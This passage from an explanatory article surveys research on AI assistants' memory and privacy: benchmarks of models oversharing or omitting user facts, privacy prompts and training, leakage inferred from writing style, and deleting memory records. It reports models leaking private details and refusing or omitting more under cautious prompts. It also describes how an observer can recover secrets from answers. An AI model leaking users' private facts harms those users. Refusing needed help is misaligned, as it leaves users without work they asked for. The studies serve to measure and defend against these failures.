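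Headings protect against a careless reader, but someone who asks the assistant to list what it remembers can get as much as before, because every record is still in the prompt. A developer could pass on only the records under the relevant heading, but a question about one part of life can depend on a fact filed under another. If Nadia asks for help choosing a boxing class, the question falls under hobbies, but the record that matters most, that she takes a blood thinner, is under health. Blood thinners make a blow to the head much more dangerous.

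## Letting the model see a fact but not state it

Like headings, some other remedies leave every record in the prompt. They use an instruction, extra training or a check on the finished answer to keep details the task doesn't need out of the answer.

This protects Nadia only from people who see the answers. The provider stores the records and runs the reader, so it sees everything, and so does anyone who breaks into the store.

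Because the records stay intact, answers get worse only when the reader leaves out something the task needed or refuses to help.

### How often readers say too much

CIMemories, a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, measures both oversharing and omission. It has ten invented users with about 46 tasks each, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labelled each of a user's attributes as necessary or inappropriate for each task, ten times in each of three roles ranging from someone who distrusts organisations to someone unconcerned about privacy. Only unanimous labels counted, so the test covers fairly clear cases. A typical task had about 7 necessary attributes and 84 inappropriate ones.

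The reader receives the whole profile and writes the message, and another model lists the attributes that the message states in full. The two measures are

completeness = necessary attributes stated / necessary attributes, averaged over tasks

violation rate = attributes ever stated where inappropriate / attributes inappropriate for at least one task.

The violation rate is a worst-case measure. The reader does every task five times, and an attribute counts as violated if even one of the resulting messages improperly reveals it. When GPT-5 did 40 tasks once each, its violation rate was 9.6%, or about 14 of a typical user's 147 attributes. With five attempts at each task, the rate rose to 25.1%, because the model leaked different attributes on different attempts at the same prompt.

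| Reader | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Models that revealed less also tended to give less complete answers, but the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.35. The top and bottom rows fit this pattern much better than the rows between them. GPT-5, for example, revealed less than half as much as Mistral 7B and scored ten points higher on completeness.

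Tests within a single model give better evidence of a trade-off. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 increasingly strict privacy prompts, the strictest asking for only the attributes the task could not be done without. Violations and completeness both fell. They conclude that the cautious wording simply made the model say less. Reasoning before answering worked better for Qwen3 30B, reducing violations with almost no effect on completeness.

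Many of the mistakes were details on the right subject that the message didn't need. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 stated 81.7% of the necessary financial attributes, but its violation rate for other financial attributes was 14.3%. Filtering the records to those under a "finance" heading wouldn't prevent such mistakes. Among the stranger mistakes, one message told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, and another gave an employer's benefits office a divorce case number.

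The standard prompt encouraged disclosure by asking for a "complete message" and telling the reader to take the memories into account. But an attribute counted as revealed only if the message gave its entire value, which lowers both the violation rate and completeness. For example, telling Nadia's landlord that she takes "a blood thinner" might not count as revealing apixaban.

Withholding facts may also get harder as the memory store grows. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate attributes to GPT-5's prompt and kept the necessary ones fixed, violations rose steadily and completeness stayed the same.

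### Results for newer models

Besides their filters, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on users' own questions with all the memories in the prompt. The median rate of leakage into unrelated answers was 53%, but the range was very wide:

| Reader | Leakage | Failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
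| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91% | 12% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any one of three answers leaked, so the 53% is not an estimate of everyday leakage. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest mistakes with helpful memories and was still among the models that leaked less, so using memories well doesn't have to mean leaking more. Reasoning reduced leakage in one family of models and increased it in another.

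Prompts also affected the results in this test. Across five models, telling the reader to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced leakage but also suppressed useful memories. A prompt that an automatic method had refined using examples of failures struck a better balance. It told the reader to sort memories into those that were directly relevant, relevant only as context, or irrelevant.

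*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both since superseded), as agents that send messages on a user's behalf. The agents could draw on stored memories and sources such as emails and calendars. An answer was "clean" if it leaked nothing sensitive and included everything the task needed. The arrows show the effect of adding a privacy prompt.

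| Reader | Leaks | Omissions | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |

With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the prompt reduced leaks without causing more omissions. That is more encouraging than the results from CIMemories, although the prompts and tasks differed. With Claude, the prompt reduced leaks but caused more omissions, though the share of clean answers still rose.

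Even with the prompt, GPT-5.5 leaked in about one scenario in seven. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which open models leaked, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the judges, guided by notes from human annotators, so each helped judge its own answers.

### An instruction or a second model

Yang and colleagues compared several of these remedies on MemJoin, whose secrets can be inferred only by combining several conversations. They replaced the reader's short instruction not to volunteer private facts with an instruction to share only what the task needed and a warning that records could reveal more in combination.

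| Source of the records | Secrets disclosed | Answers refusing all or part |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% → 13.2% | 7.2% → 2.6% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 3.9% |
| LangMem | 5.9% → 4.5% | 9.8% → 9.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% → 4.9% | 5.6% → 10.5% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% → 4.9% | 7.1% → 15.2% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% → 5.9% | 10.0% → 18.8% |
| Full history | 23.0% → 13.9% | 3.9% → 5.5% |

Disclosure fell by about half with the three memory systems where refusals roughly doubled, and changed little with the three where refusals didn't rise. This suggests that the instruction worked mainly by making the reader decline more often, but with the full history, disclosure fell by 40% with few extra refusals. It isn't clear why one instruction had such different effects on the same reader, and a developer couldn't have predicted them without testing.

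Checking finished answers was much more effective. Yang and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which could leave it unchanged, delete parts of it, or replace it with a refusal if nothing useful would remain. Disclosure fell to zero with A-Mem and to 0.3% with MemGPT. Across all six memory systems, the number of answers that stated a complete secret fell from 546 to 5.

Measured task completion also rose, from 20.1% to 27.8% with A-Mem and from 18.1% to 28.1% with MemGPT, but the gain came from the 84 tasks that penalise unrelated personal details, which the second model deletes. Average completion on those tasks rose from 21.4% to 54.8%. On the other 204, it fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%.

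The test also made the second model's task easier by giving it a description of what the recipient was entitled to know and lists of the kinds of detail that were necessary, prohibited or disputed. When Nadia asks for a letter to her landlord, nobody supplies such lists, and working them out is the hard part of the problem. The second model was also probably far more capable than the reader it corrected. If a different company runs the second model, that company also sees Nadia's unedited answers.

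The second model could only delete text, so it could remove a sentence about apixaban from the letter, but if that sentence also contained the date her rent was due, it couldn't reword it to keep only the date. Letting the model rewrite answers would solve this but could introduce errors.

### Training a reader to be discreet

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained for contextual integrity using CI-RL, which rewards answers that contain required words and penalises those that contain forbidden ones. The trained model uses a prompt that makes it reason about what it should share, so Yang and colleagues also gave the original model that prompt, which separates the prompt's effect from that of the training. The figures below are averages calculated from their results for the six memory systems, and completion covers only the 204 tasks that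 don't score omission.

| Reader | Secrets disclosed | Tasks completed with memory | Tasks completed without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 4.3% | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| Original model, reasoning prompt | 1.6% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Trained model, reasoning prompt | 0.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The prompt cut disclosure by nearly two-thirds and barely changed task completion. Training halved the remaining disclosure, but the reader then completed no more tasks with memory than without it. About half of memory's benefit remained when measured by the helpfulness score. These differences are based on few completed tasks, but completion fell with every memory system, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

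CI-RL checks answers for words from a list, and a model can avoid the forbidden ones by saying less. Tamber and colleagues wanted training to reflect what people consider a leak or an omission. They showed 599 people pairs of answers to 1,350 scenarios and asked them to mark leaks and omissions, choose the better answer and explain why.

During training, the model writes four new answers to a scenario. A judge reads people's comments on the two original answers, then compares the new answers in pairs. Each new answer's reward is its average margin over the others. Very short answers lose points, since the model could otherwise learn to avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

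| Reader | Leaks | Omissions | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, original | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron after CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron after training on people's judgements | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on people's judgements | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |

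Both methods reduced leaks, but CI-RL caused more omissions. The advantage of using people's judgements was large for Nemotron and modest for Qwen. The omission figures are less reliable because annotators saw only the two answers, not the records behind them, and could easily miss something that both answers left out. They also agreed about omissions only slightly more than chance would predict.

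Even after training, about two-thirds of Nemotron's answers leaked or omitted something, compared with 37% of GPT-5.5's answers when it had no privacy prompt. If answer quality is the only concern, using a stronger reader helps more than training a weaker one. But a model as small as Nemotron could run on Nadia's own device, so the provider would never need to see her records.

### When ordinary training weakens discretion

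Training a model for another purpose can make it more likely to reveal private facts. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, trained six models on 3,000 invented exchanges with an office assistant. In one version, the assistant used any emails or files it considered relevant, while in the other it asked the user before looking at them. The assistant solved the user's problem in both versions, and neither contained a privacy violation.

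The models that learned to act without asking became much worse at judging what to share in unrelated situations. Their accuracy on PrivacyLens, a test for agents that use tools, fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. On CIMemories, which more closely resembles an assistant's memory, it fell by 15%. The models that learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%.

Real training data had a similar but smaller effect. Training on conversations about emotional situations lowered two models' accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20% and 24%. Customer-support conversations lowered it by 17% and 19%, while maths problems made almost no difference. Scores for general knowledge and refusing harmful tasks hardly changed, so the usual pre-release checks would not have revealed the problem.

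Goel and colleagues used older models, none later than GPT-4.1, and newer ones may do better. Still, a company that adapts a model to sound warmer or resolve complaints faster should repeat its privacy tests afterwards, because the model may no longer withhold facts it withheld before.

### What an answer reveals without stating it

Leaving a fact out of an answer may not hide it completely, because the records in the prompt can affect how the model writes about everything else. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write emails for CIMemories tasks, with a random selection from 15 memories about one user in each prompt. They then trained a small model on such emails to guess whether a given memory had been in the prompt.

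The small model detected 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 31.9% of those that weren't. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At that false-alarm rate, the small model detected 14.0%. One email about performance at work never mentioned that the user had read two books on adoption, but the small model still detected that memory.

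A single guess of this kind is weak evidence. At the first setting, a positive result only doubles the odds that the memory was present. At the stricter setting, it multiplies them by almost six, but the small model then misses 86% of the memories. The experiment covered one invented user and tested whether a known memory was present, not whether an observer could discover an unknown one.

The observer also needs to know which model wrote the emails and to query that model many times beforehand. Nadia's landlord is unlikely to do this, but a company that receives messages from thousands of people's assistants could do it once and apply the result to every message. The tests in this section would miss such leaks because they count only facts that an answer states or clearly implies.

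Telling a model more forcefully to keep a secret can backfire. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues told models to protect a secret number and then gave them harmless tasks, such as making up lists of numbers. Many models avoided the secret number so consistently that a trained observer could identify it from its absence. Stronger confidentiality instructions made the number easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while the wording made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The secrets were random digits, so the result may not apply to a fact like Nadia's prescription.

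Fairoze and colleagues argue that a real defence would make the reader's answers almost equally likely whatever the secret is. For a short number, a developer could train the reader to produce every possible value equally often. The researchers don't know how to do the same for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the ways a fact might affect what the reader writes. The noisy views that Kim and colleagues tested avoid this problem because the reader never receives the records.

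## Deleting a fact at the user's request

A reader can leave a fact out of every answer while the fact stays in the store. If Nadia wants her court date deleted, the assistant has to find every record that contains it.

Suppose she first wrote, "I have a court date on 12 March. Can you help me ask my manager for the day off?" A system that keeps extracted facts, summaries and linked notes could then hold three more records:

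| Record | Text |
|---|---|
| Extracted fact | "Nadia has a court date on 12 March" |
| Monthly summary | "Nadia prepared for a hearing and hired a babysitter" |
| Linked note | "Nadia's babysitter is Ines. Context: Nadia needed her for the day in court" |

Deleting the original message leaves all three in place. A search for "court date" finds the first, but the summary uses a different word, and the note mentions the court only in the description a model added when linking the two subjects. Deleting the summary and the note would remove their references to the hearing, but it would also remove the name of Nadia's babysitter.

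Each record also has an embedding, which the system computed from the original text. If the system blanks out the words but keeps the old embedding, a question about courts may still retrieve that record.

### Deleting the messages but not the summaries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested deletion with the same planted codes they used to study summaries. In 50 histories, they deleted the codes in several ways, then tried to extract them again. The last column gives the results for Gemma when the system stored key facts.

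| Method | Original messages | Summaries | Codes still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw text only | Code removed, old embedding kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw text, then new summaries | Code removed, new embedding | Rewritten from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Code removed, new embedding | Code removed, new embedding | 0% |
| Redaction | "[REDACTED]" replaces the code | "[REDACTED]" replaces the code | 0% |

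The percentages are what they call the forgetting residue score. For each layer of memory (original messages or summaries), it is the average extraction rate after deletion:

residue of a layer = codes still extracted from that layer / codes planted.

The table shows the score for the worse layer, so clean messages can't make up for a leaking summary.

Deleting only the raw text cut the residue from 79% to zero when there were no summaries, but had no measurable effect when there were. With GPT-4o-mini, 22% of codes were still recoverable, almost the same as with Gemma.

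The figure is as low as 20% because the summariser had already dropped most of the codes. A real fact such as a court date would probably survive more often.

The reported failure rates of zero are less certain than they look. If a method failed in 6% of histories, a test of 50 histories would still find no failures about one time in twenty. The published intervals run from zero to zero only because resampling a set of zeros always gives zeros.

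A code is also easier to purge fully than a court date. The code is the same string everywhere, so a program can find each copy, but recognizing "hearing" or "day in court" as a reference to the court date requires some understanding of the text. Writing new summaries from cleaned messages avoids part of this problem, because the system only needs to know which conversations mentioned the fact, not how it was worded in each summary.

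### Deleting everything connected to the fact

A system could instead record which memories the model read when it wrote each new one, then delete every memory that traces back to the unwanted message. Lin and colleagues tried this on A-Mem, the system of linked notes. They invented 12 cases, each with five initial records, one or two of which contained a secret marker, and built each case twice. Straight after the deletion, they asked for the marker in two ways and asked one question about an unrelated fact. They repeated these questions after adding five more records.

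| Store | Secret recovered, at once | Secret recovered, later | Unrelated fact recovered, at once | Unrelated fact recovered, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Source deleted | 3 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Source and all linked records deleted | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Rebuilt without the secret | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

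(The three missing answers in the first row are ones that a checking program rejected, although the raw replies were correct.)

Following the links from the secret and deleting every record they led to removed the secret, but it also emptied the store. When A-Mem writes a note, the model first reads similar older notes, and the log adds a link from each of those to the new one, whether or not the model used it. In a store of five records, the model reads most of the earlier ones every time. If Nadia's court date was stored first, deleting it could also delete the note about her taste for vegetarian food, although the two facts are unrelated.

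Larger stores didn't reliably solve this. Lin and colleagues built eight stores, with 12 to 96 records each. In six, the links from the secret reached every record, some through a chain of eight or nine links. In a seventh, they reached 11 of 12 records. They stayed local only in the eighth, where they reached 5 of 96. The writing order and the secret's position both varied between stores, so it isn't clear why the eighth differed.

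Deleting only the source looks like the better compromise in the table, although it lost a third of the unrelated facts. Both builds kept 8 of 12, perhaps because in a few cases the unrelated fact was in the deleted record itself. Deleting the source also doesn't always remove the secret. In another test, Lin and colleagues used four histories of 12 records, in which some later records drew conclusions from earlier ones. After they deleted the source, the secret was still recoverable in all four, and every unrelated question still got a correct answer. Whether deleting the source is enough seems to depend on how often later records repeat its contents.

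An incomplete log causes the opposite error. When Lin and colleagues randomly discarded half the links, following the remaining links missed 37% of the linked records on average. When the missing half was one continuous stretch, as after a logging failure, it missed 79%.

A deleted fact can also return if an outside source supplies it again. In one test history, the researchers resubmitted the deleted message five updates after the store had passed its second check, and the secret was recoverable from then on. A register of withdrawn messages prevented this in the test. Nadia would have the same problem if her assistant re-imported a calendar that still listed the hearing.

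### Rebuilding records instead of deleting them

The best standard for deletion is a store that never held the secret, as in the last row of the table. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants against this standard. One copy of an assistant receives a message containing a code, builds its memory and then deletes the message. A second copy goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead. If only the first can produce the code afterwards, the deleted message must be the reason.

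With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, one direct question after deletion recovered the code for 68% of 200 invented users, and from none of the copies that had never received it. The figure is high partly because the "summary" in this test is the original messages joined word for word. For 150 users it contained the whole code, so the result mostly measures how well a small model can read it out. For the other 50, separate records held only parts of the code, and the question recovered none of these codes.

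In a second experiment, which is more informative about real memories, Saleh and colleagues split a code into a region, a word and a number and stored these in separate records. This time the models had every part and a public rule for combining them. The whole code appeared nowhere in memory, but three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing the number stopped full reconstruction, though the models still revealed the region and the word in at least 66% of cases. In Nadia's store, one record might say that she took 12 March off and another that she needed the day for a hearing. Together these would reveal her court date, even though neither contains the words "court date".

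*AfterDeleteBench* separates three events that are easy to confuse. The assistant may reconstruct a deleted fact in an answer, write it back into memory, or produce it again in a new session. Lin and colleagues report these rates for the 200 users, in a version of the test that allowed more than one question:

| Treatment | Reconstructed | Written back | Produced in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
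| Source deleted | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
| Source deleted, write filter added | 73.5% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Source deleted, summaries rebuilt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The write filter compares each proposed memory with a keyed fingerprint of the deleted value, so the system doesn't have to keep the value itself. The filter stops exact copies from being saved again but doesn't remove the code from the summary that already contains it. It would also miss "12/3" if the fingerprint was of "12 March".

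The filter seems to have made the code more likely to appear in a new session, but Saleh and colleagues trace this kind of reversal to the scoring. Their prompt asked for the code in one part of a structured reply, while the scoring program looked in another. In a later check with Qwen, allowing the assistant to write the code back lowered the official count from 72 to 55 out of 76, although all 76 replies contained the code either way. With Mistral and Phi-3, the mismatch produced an official recovery rate of zero, which would have led a tester who trusted it to conclude that the deletion had worked, even though about three-quarters of the replies contained the code.

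Rebuilding removed the code because the benchmark has a complete record of which messages went into each summary. The system discards every summary that used the deleted message and makes a new one from the messages that remain. In Nadia's store, this would remove the hearing and keep Ines. Lin and colleagues' version lost everything because it deleted linked records without replacing them.

There is little evidence yet on whether rebuilding makes later answers worse. Saleh and colleagues asked 100 ordinary questions before and after rebuilding, and the system scored perfectly both times, but the answers were also available in other records, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. Rebuilding also requires the original messages, so a system that discards conversations after summarising them lacks the source it needs when a user asks it to forget one fact.

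### Facts that are out of use but still stored

Some systems respond to a request to forget by changing how the reader treats the fact. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that never rewrites a fact's text. When a user asks it to forget something, it marks the matching facts as expired and saves the request. It then puts all saved requests at the start of the reader's prompt, with a rule against relying on the information in them.

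An earlier version of Reglos stored "please forget that I take sertraline" as an especially important memory, because the model that extracted facts treated it as a request to remember. The assistant answered none of nine development questions about forgotten facts correctly. When Reglos saved the request as a retraction and applied the new rule, the assistant answered eight correctly.

PersonaMem-v2 has multiple-choice questions in which the correct reply doesn't draw on a fact the user has asked the assistant to forget. Reglos got 78.1% of these right, compared with 61.3% for MemOS, 42.8% for EverOS and 11.8% for Mem0. Mem0 did worse than guessing, so its memories apparently steered the reader towards replies that used that fact.

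Part of Reglos's lead may not carry over to ordinary chat, where an assistant has no list of ready-made replies to compare, although it could write several drafts. Reglos scored 64.4% before its developers added a trained search model and three rules. One rule checks each answer option against the user's requests to forget, and removing it cancelled the entire gain from the additions on validation questions of all types. Another rule withholds all memory when the closest match to a question is a conversation about something forgotten. That could have caused collateral loss, but accuracy on users' own preferences stayed level, at 65.6% before the additions and 66.1% after.

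None of this removes the fact from the store. If Nadia asks Reglos to forget her court date on 12 March, her request, including the date, becomes part of the prompt for every later question, even unrelated ones. Before the request, the reader would have received the date only when a search returned it. The request might therefore make it easier for someone to extract her memories. Reglos has a separate control for deleting entries, but the 78.1% measures whether the reader avoids forgotten facts, not whether they have been deleted.

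Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. There are exceptions, for example for data that someone needs for a legal claim. The right covers personal data in any form the organisation holds it, so it applies to a summary that mentions Nadia's hearing as well as to her original message. Instructing the assistant to ignore the hearing would probably not count as erasure.

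Other duties concern what a system may say. Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) point out in *Deletion Isn't Enough* that these duties often apply to a statement, while systems that search documents enforce them by removing or restricting records. A system can then appear to comply and still state the forbidden fact in an answer. An assistant with both kinds of duty needs to pass two tests, one on its stored records and one on its answers. Passing both doesn't undo earlier disclosures, such as an email that already told Nadia's landlord about the hearing.

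### How to test a deletion

The experiments suggest a procedure that a developer could run on any memory system:

1. Build three stores from the same conversations. Leave the first alone, use the second for the deletion, and replace the sensitive message with a neutral one before building the third.
2. Delete the fact from the second store in the way a user would, then search its records for the fact and its parts.
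3. Ask all three assistants for the fact directly, in other words, and through tasks that would draw on it. Read the full replies, since a scoring program may miss a disclosure.
4. Ask unrelated questions, including some whose answers came up in the same conversation as the deleted fact.
5. Add several new conversations, start a new session and repeat both sets of questions. If the assistant imports data from elsewhere, run the import again too.

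The store that never held the fact makes it possible to tell leaks from guesses. If the assistant names 12 March after the deletion but never does so with this store, the date has survived somewhere. The untouched store, which still holds the fact, shows whether the questions could reveal it at all. *AfterDeleteBench* has no untouched store, so its results can't show what share of the recoverable information a deletion removed.

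Collateral loss is the difference between the third store and the second in correct answers to unrelated questions. In the A-Mem experiment, five records after the deletion, it was 25 points for deleting the source alone and 92 points for deleting everything linked to it. The comparison allows for ordinary forgetting. By then, even the store that never held the secret failed to give 2 of the 24 unrelated facts.

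A test of this kind needs many separate deletions because questions about the same fact aren't independent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of deletions leave a recoverable fact, it needs about 300 deletions with no leaks.
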